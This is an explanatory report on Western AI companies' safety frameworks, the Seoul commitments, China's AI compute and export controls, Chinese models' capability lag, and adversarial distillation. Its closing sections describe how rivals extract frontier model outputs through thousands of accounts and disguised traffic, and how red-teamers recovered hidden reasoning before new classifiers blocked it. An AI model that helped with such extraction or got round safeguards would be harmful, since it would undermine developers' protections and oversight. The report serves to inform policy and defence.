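# AI programmes in China, Russia, India and other non-Western countries, and what they mean for the safety commitments of Western AI companies

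## What do Western AI companies promise, and why do developers elsewhere matter?

Since September 2023, AI companies in the United States and a few allied countries have published rules for themselves on how they will test, secure and, if necessary, withhold dangerous models. China has several developers whose best models trail the best American ones by months, and Russia, India, South Korea and the Gulf states also have AI programmes. A rule that OpenAI or Anthropic (the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude) sets for itself does not bind developers in China or Russia, so it is unclear how much such rules can do for AI safety worldwide.

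The rules concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, it can still do so a year later, when it is far behind the frontier and several other companies can build its equal.

"Non-Western" is a loose label for the developers outside this group. It covers rivals of the United States (China and Russia), partners (India and the United Arab Emirates) and a treaty ally (South Korea). Readers can infer from it roughly where a developer is based, but very little about which safety rules the developer follows.

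### How a safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a company states which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if a model has them. Its central part is an if-then promise. OpenAI's promise is a useful example because a model triggered it in 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can run whole attacks by itself against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then secure the model to a matching standard, add safeguards against misuse before releasing it, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely in-house. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many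 well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. At that level, the safeguards also apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. Until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, the framework requires it to "halt further development".

Testing determines whether the "if" has been met and the "then" applies. OpenAI evaluates its models' capabilities during development and before release, and tries to draw out everything a model can do, since a less thorough test could miss that the model has crossed the threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them.

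On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, noted that the threshold had been theoretical until then. Two days later, OpenAI released the model with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

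OpenAI went ahead with the release 27 days after the first warning, and it is hard to tell from outside whether it kept its promise or bent it. The framework requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides what counts as adequate, so it can carry on within its own rules if it specifies them quickly. It was also rewriting those rules at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Still, the threshold did lead the company to stop some work and tighten its controls.

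Other frameworks follow the same general plan, but some leave parts out. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, found twelve frameworks at the end of 2025 and compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve include measures against misuse of a released model, and eleven cover the security of the model itself. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development, so a company can publish a framework without saying when it would stop. The dangers that come up most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automated AI research. But Cohere, a Canadian company, writes mostly about risks such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

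### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the closest thing to a common promise across borders. Companies signed them in May 2024 at an AI summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. Sixteen companies signed initially, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework, with thresholds for intolerable risk, before the next summit in early 2025. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

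The commitments are voluntary, and the companies that sign them judge for themselves whether the remaining risks are low enough. An earlier edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the clause in full: companies will go ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds".

The number of signatories has grown from sixteen, the figure many accounts still give, to twenty. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records further organisations joining in an update of 7 February 2025, and METR puts the additions at four. Three are 01.AI, MiniMax and NVIDIA, which are listed as signatories in METR's undated *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The fourth seems to be Magic, an American start-up on the same list. Seven of the twenty signatories are non-Western.

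| Country | Signatory | Signed | Among METR's twelve frameworks (December 2025)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Zhipu | May 2024 | No |
| China | 01.AI | By February 2025 | No |
| China | MiniMax | By February 2025 | No |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | May 2024 | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | No |
| South Korea | Naver | May 2024 | Yes |
| South Korea | Samsung Electronics | May 2024 | No (it has a framework for AI that runs on devices) |

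Some Western signatories also missed the deadline. METR lists France's Mistral AI and the American company Inflection AI, along with the Chinese firms, as signatories without a framework, and IBM had only summarised its existing practices.

The absences matter more than the late homework. No Russian or Indian company signed. Nor did DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance, which are among China's most important developers. The organisers did approach Chinese companies before the summit, according to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, but only Zhipu signed there. (Seventeen Chinese companies, DeepSeek among them, signed a separate domestic pledge that December.)

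### Weights, compute and distillation

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who holds them can run the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access, so it can refuse requests, check accounts, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw them. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, unlike their American counterparts.

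Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute the last one took. This is why the United States tries to slow Chinese AI through export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chip-making machines abroad.

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it gains some of the stronger model's abilities. It doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights. Distillation is one form of fast-following, which means advancing more cheaply by staying behind a leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares fast-following to cycling in another rider's slipstream. Chinese companies can also adopt efficiency techniques that American companies have already proven, or train on the same specialised datasets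 at lower cost.

### Three separate claims

People who argue about company safety rules often treat three separate claims as one: that the rules reduce the risk from a company's own models, that they influence other developers, and that they determine how AI turns out for the world. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others.

The claim about a company's own models is the easiest to defend. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer built and how it tested them. He says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. This seems right for a company's own models. In the Astra episode, for example, OpenAI's framework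 led it to put controls on a dangerous model, which it might otherwise have done later or not at all.

Influence on other developers is harder to show. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company's commercial success leads companies to compete on safety. In the later essay, he says that when someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but suspects that some candidates name the practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. His larger objection is that Anthropic also has to race to build powerful AI to take part in a race to the top, which spurs its rivals on. He thinks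 this is a poor trade if the "top" is still nowhere near safe enough.

Amodei's evidence is also limited to his own account of a job market in which the same engineers choose between a handful of employers. It is unclear how much pressure from that market affects a company hiring in Hangzhou.

Even supporters of the Seoul commitments did not claim that they would determine global outcomes. In the UK government announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but said other regulation would have to accompany them, and the South Korean minister said no single country or company could achieve AI safety alone. Someone who wants help with an attack will look for the least guarded model that is good enough for the job, so ten well-guarded models do not stop them if an eleventh is open. One careless developer may also be enough to cause a loss of control over AI.

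That argument can be taken too far. The least guarded model is often weaker than the best models and released later, so defenders can use the better models to prepare before it comes out.

### Four conditions

For the rules of a few companies to determine global outcomes, four main conditions would have to hold: coverage, lead, containment and durability. This report uses them to sort the evidence, and they don't come from an official standard. They concern only how far the rules reach. Mowshowitz worries that safeguards that reached everyone could still be too weak.

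Coverage means that the rules bind every developer able to build dangerous systems. It fails if a company that has signed no commitments trains a model that can write working cyberattacks and releases it untested. The number of developers able to build such systems grows as methods spread and costs fall.

Lead means that developers bound by safety commitments reach a dangerous capability first, and early enough to use the extra time. It fails if a careful company holds a model back for a year and a rival with no such rule matches it in six months. Developers can use the time to help fix software flaws before attackers have a similar model. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws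 in the Firefox browser, all rated high-severity by Mozilla, its maker. It also reports that Mozilla had begun to release fixes.

Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, or projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. ChinaTalk puts China about six to seven months behind. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Amodei and describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes from US policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and a target like that can always serve as a reason to put off slowing down.

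Containment means that others do not get what the bound developers build. It fails if thieves copy a model's weights, because the account checks and monitoring stay on the company's servers. It can also fail more slowly, through distillation. In November, OpenAI reported a rise in attempts to misuse AI, including by groups trying to distill its models, according to CNA.

Durability means that the promises survive competition. They don't survive if a company sees a rival pull ahead and rewrites the rule that would have made it stop. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for their own revision. That is sensible when knowledge of the risks changes this fast, but it also makes it easy for a company under pressure to escape its commitments. The law can partly prevent this, as California's Senate Bill 53 does by requiring large frontier developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

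Three of the four conditions can partly substitute for one another. If the rules bound every capable developer, it would matter much less who came first or whose weights leaked. A long lead with tight containment would make gaps in coverage less urgent, at least for a while. Durability has no substitute, because the other three conditions all assume that the companies keep their word.

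## How does China organise its AI effort, and where does its computing power come from?

Private companies build China's leading AI models and compete for customers. The state sets goals, pays for part of the chip industry and sometimes tells companies what not to buy. Most of the companies' computing power comes from American chips, even though the United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022.

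### Plans, money and companies

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. The plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion). In August 2025, the State Council added a programme called "AI Plus" to increase the use of AI. It aims for AI devices and agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% in six priority fields by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, which the national legislature adopted in March 2026, continues AI Plus and gives high priority to self-reliance in chips.

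The Chinese state has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter export controls. Its main chip fund predates the American export controls. Some local governments give start-ups vouchers for computing power. Chinese AI companies also make money from sales to government, as well as to businesses, according to *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI.

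Three of the main developers are large technology groups with income from other businesses. Alibaba (online shopping and cloud computing) and Tencent (games and messaging) are listed companies, while ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is still private. Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

The others are much smaller. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, whose founder also runs DeepSeek. Moonshot, a Beijing company funded by outside investors, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. A column in the Hindustan Times, *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, put Z.ai's backing from Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese state funds at $1.5 billion. The United States added Z.ai to a trade blacklist in January 2025,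 accusing it of helping to modernise China's military, which the company disputes.

Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a survey for investors, reports a Goldman Sachs projection that five American technology groups would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance.

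### Does China run one national project?

American debates often treat Chinese AI as a single state project to build human-level AI, and there is some basis for this. Anthropic describes China's labs as under the Communist Party's "jurisdiction and control". *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, a commentary in Mint, says the party commands even private firms and can mobilise massive resources. At least one leading developer has state investment, and the 2017 plan openly aims for world leadership in AI.

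These facts show that the state has power over the companies, but not that it has combined them into a single project. The national plans' headline targets concern industry size and adoption, and none sets a date for human-level AI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, also reads the 2017 plan and AI Plus as efforts to work AI into manufacturing, health care, research and public services. He says that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, are short of both chips and capital. A government racing to build human-level AI would presumably pool its scarce chips in one or two places, but Moonshot rents computing power abroad on its own account.

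In January 2026, the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's best chips. According to 80,000 Hours, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect China's own chip industry. This suggests that reaching human-level AI as fast as possible is not the government's top priority. It also shows that Beijing can hold back a whole industry with an instruction. The evidence better fits a state that steers separate companies than one that runs a single national project, though Beijing could create such a project later. This matters for the coverage condition because a Western company hoping to spread a safety practice faces many separate Chinese developers, while Beijing could impose the practice on all of them.

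### How large is the compute gap?

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a leading chip of 2022) that would do as many calculations per second. The unit ignores memory and software, so it overstates the performance of some chips and understates that of others.

The United States is widely said to have 16 times China's AI computing power. 80,000 Hours uses this figure without naming its source. Heffernan traces it to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and describes it more narrowly as an advantage in training compute. IFP used the ratio to work out how far ahead American models should be if Chinese companies could not distill them.

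Comparisons of whole countries give lower ratios. Epoch AI combined customs records with estimates of Chinese production and found that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US advantage at about 10 to 1. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives China about 15% of the world's compute and other countries 10%, which leaves about 75% for the United States, a ratio of about 5 to 1.

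Comparisons between individual labs give higher ratios. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, who led technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. A ratio of 16 is therefore plausible for leading labs' training compute, but it is probably too high for the two countries as a whole.

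The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026. It adds up chips by the route through which Chinese companies got access to them:

| Route | H100-equivalents (central estimate) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
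| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |

The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI estimates for the world. A colleague at ChinaTalk reached nearly the same number by estimating the compute that China's models would need, but ChinaTalk is confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude. OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the five largest American developers together used about 6.1 million, the sum of the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

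The podcast also claims that American chips will supply about two-thirds of Chinese compute by the end of 2027, but 80,000 Hours does not explain the basis for that forecast. In ChinaTalk's table, everything except the Chinese-made chips already made up 68% of the total in early 2026, which is about the forecast share if all the rented chips are American. The American share of chips physically inside China is only about half, because that count leaves out the rented chips.

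### Making chips at home

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Since early 2024, Chinese customers have acquired roughly 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C, by ChinaTalk's count. Together, these have about as much computing power as 700,000 Nvidia H100s. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several others also design chips, but their chips are fewer or much less powerful.

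One bottleneck in China's chip production is a lack of advanced lithography machines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, so Chinese factories use older ones. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* concludes that the limits on chip-making tools have significantly slowed the growth of China's chip industry.

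The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. China cannot make enough of it, and the United States has banned its sale to China since December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 contain Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The podcast said the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. That fits an IFP estimate, which Feith cites in a paper for the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank. IFP put American production in 2026 at 6.89 million B300-equivalents (the B300 is a newer Nvidia chip) and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000. The American figure is 43 to 111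 times Huawei's, so 50 is near the low end. This ratio covers only new production, and China's stock of compute is much larger than its own factories could have supplied.

Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by wiring many of them together. According to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, this doesn't solve the problem of quantity, because systems with thousands of chips help little if Huawei can build only a few of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

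### Buying and smuggling American chips

The US has gradually narrowed the range of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies can legally buy. It restricted the A100 in October 2022, and Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China. These chips exchanged data with each other more slowly than the originals but calculated about as fast, so the US restricted them too in October 2023. Their successor, the H20, had only about 15% of the H200's raw calculating power, but its fast memory makes it good at running finished models, an advantage that counts in H100-equivalents do not reflect. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025.

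ChinaTalk's totals exclude H200 orders, which were still unresolved in April 2026. Large deliveries could change the totals drastically. Chinese firms have bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Gamers and designers normally use these cards, which fall just under the export limits.

Smuggling is harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, a ChinaTalk simulation based on reported cases gave a central estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents. That estimate was 240,000 before news broke of an alleged plot by Supermicro executives to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Because one court case raised it by 30%, the estimate is a weak guide to smuggling that nobody has detected. Epoch AI's central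 estimate is higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025.

Trade records provide limited evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Enforcement seems to reduce this trade. After American pressure, Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours.

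### Renting abroad, and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can also rent time on American chips in foreign data centres instead of importing them. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, banned shipments of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule did not expressly address whether the ban covered renting, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. Data centres in South-East Asia grew quickly to meet Chinese demand.

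Chinese companies seem able to train large models on chips they rent abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited by Anthropic. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers full of Nvidia chips. 80,000 Hours recounts that they carried their training data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but engineers can move the data once and leave it there.

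BIS closed much of this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced American chips to any data centre worldwide if they know it gives a Chinese-owned company more computing power than roughly 750 H100s, a tiny number beside the fleets of the big American labs. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres and covers access through middlemen, and that most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence unless the customer is American-owned. Data centres already renting to Chinese companies above the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

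BIS maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. But it had earlier advised companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, in guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. Both actions could help anyone who challenges the rule in court.

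Reports of the effects on Chinese releases rely mostly on anonymous sources. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes the delay to reduced access to chips. But the Reuters source blamed it partly on American companies' safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could push the release into 2027. The rule was only days old, so it can hardly have caused the original delay.

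Moonshot has more to lose, because it prefers overseas providers and, according to one of Reuters' sources, could not find enough computing power in China to replace them. If it loses all overseas access, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, and its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027. The company is looking for data centres in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, The Business Times reports. The delays are worst-case forecasts, and it is not yet clear how many licences BIS will grant.

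If the forecasts prove right, the lead of the American companies will grow for a reason unrelated to their own safety rules. A company that wants to use its lead to slow down would then depend on Washington keeping the controls in place and on Chinese developers not finding a substitute. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that Alibaba also relies heavily on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its chips (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026). He called 2027 critical for finding out whether those systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the shift to domestic chips could eventually make China less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

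## How far behind the American frontier are Chinese models, and what keeps them close?

Most careful estimates put the best Chinese models about four to eight months behind the best American ones. That is a small gap for developers with so much less computing power. Chinese companies have narrowed it partly by training on the outputs of American models, though researchers disagree about how much this helps.

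### How to measure a lag

A capability lag is the time between one group of developers reaching a level of capability and another group matching it. Evaluators measure it by scoring models on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks), finding the American model that scored about the same as the best Chinese one, and comparing the dates.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch uses item response theory, a statistical method first developed for exams, to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a good result on a hard benchmark is evidence of more ability than the same result on an easy one.

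For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measures the time since the leading American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. This lag averaged seven months through December 2025. The shortest was four months and the longest was 14, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

In a newer comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a reasonable estimate of the Chinese lag. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When American models improve faster, the same gap in points takes fewer months to cover, so a shorter lag doesn't always mean that Chinese models have come closer in capability.

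All of these figures measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two can differ a lot. The blogger estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about five months behind when it came out in July 2026. But on the current trend, Chinese models would not reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after selected partners received it in April 2026 (with a 90% range of roughly 9 to 14 months).

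### Weeks or months?

Kimi K3 convinced many people that the gap had nearly closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) in tests by the evaluator Arena. Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026), in the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post, said that the American lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks.

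A week after the release, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of the model's skill at cyberattacks in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, models had to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

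In the other test, a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it six and seven times. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and called the results preliminary.

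Arena and the government testers could both be right, because they measured different skills. Moonshot published results for 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, 24 of them tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cyberattacks or biology. Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 but Fable 5 on only 12. The estimated lag also depends on the index used. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index. On a preliminary ECI score, the lag was about five months.

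Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, or publish only the flattering results. CAISI (2026) committed in advance to nine benchmarks, including two that were not public, and tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on them in April 2026. DeepSeek had reported results level with those of American models about two months old, but CAISI found the model similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

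The gaps also varied widely by skill. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, close to the 100% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On cyber tasks, their estimated scores were 32% and 71%. This pattern is consistent with DeepSeek tuning its model to public tests, but the model may also just be weaker at long practical tasks.

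CAISI's other evaluations also found Chinese models behind the American frontier. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI (2025) judged it the most capable Chinese model so far but still behind the leading American ones. CAISI (2026) later found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. On cyber tasks, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

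Scores from late 2026 give conflicting measures of the gap. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of LiveBench, a general benchmark. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model, a gap of 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. But by late November, according to Tom's Hardware, the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65.

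Neither gap can be converted directly into months. Near the top of a benchmark, a few points can take a long time to gain, and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly lowered Chinese models' scores. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests the gap could grow to nine.

| Evaluator | Chinese models | What it measured | Lag |
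|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best model on each day, 2023–2025 | General ability | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields, including cyber and mathematics | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI (preliminary) | About 5 months |
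| Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | GLM 5.3, late 2026 | General ability | 6–7 months |

Most of these estimates date models by their release, which probably makes the American lead look too short. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The public first got a model of about the same ability, Fable 5, in June, about 15 weeks later. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies tend to release models sooner after finishing them than American companies do, so it adds two months to the American lead. Those months matter when comparing research progress, but release dates are more useful for judging the risk of misuse, since most attackers can only use models they can get hold of.

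### How distillation works

A company that wants to distill a rival's model first needs access to it, through its own accounts or a reseller. It then writes a large number of prompts, and can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often (CNAS, 2026). It records the answers, along with the reasoning if the model shows it, and can throw out the bad ones. This is easy with code, because the company can run the program and see whether it works. The company then trains its own model to produce similar answers, and often does further training of its own afterwards.

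How much a model gains from distillation depends partly on how many outputs the company collected and how much compute it has for training, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). So distillation lets a company get more out of its training compute, but the company still needs that compute.

Distillation has many ordinary uses. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its best image generator into smaller versions, according to CNAS. The dispute is over "adversarial" distillation, where a company trains on a competitor's outputs without permission. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that this breaches the American companies' terms of service.

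### The campaigns and the Chinese response

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges and focused on agentic coding, in which a model writes, runs and corrects programs by itself.

The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in September was more than nine times as large. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said that Alibaba had exchanged over 151 million messages with Claude in three months. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba targeted software engineering and long tasks, and that Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company that also builds AI models, collected its customers' coding sessions.

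OpenAI also accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect outputs from American models and hiding their traffic behind third-party services, according to Just Security. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology.

Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. Chinese academics have also objected to the accusations. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique that American companies have begun to describe as theft.

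The volumes are Anthropic's own counts, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter controls on China. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, which draws on dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers about distillation from 2024 to 2026, provides some separate evidence that Chinese developers take a strong interest in the technique. But even an accurate count of messages is weak evidence of how much the resulting models improved.

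### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users. They also run classifiers (smaller models that flag suspicious requests) to catch extraction attempts, and check any reasoning that users send back to the model. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its red-teamers, the testers it asks to attack its systems, used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%.

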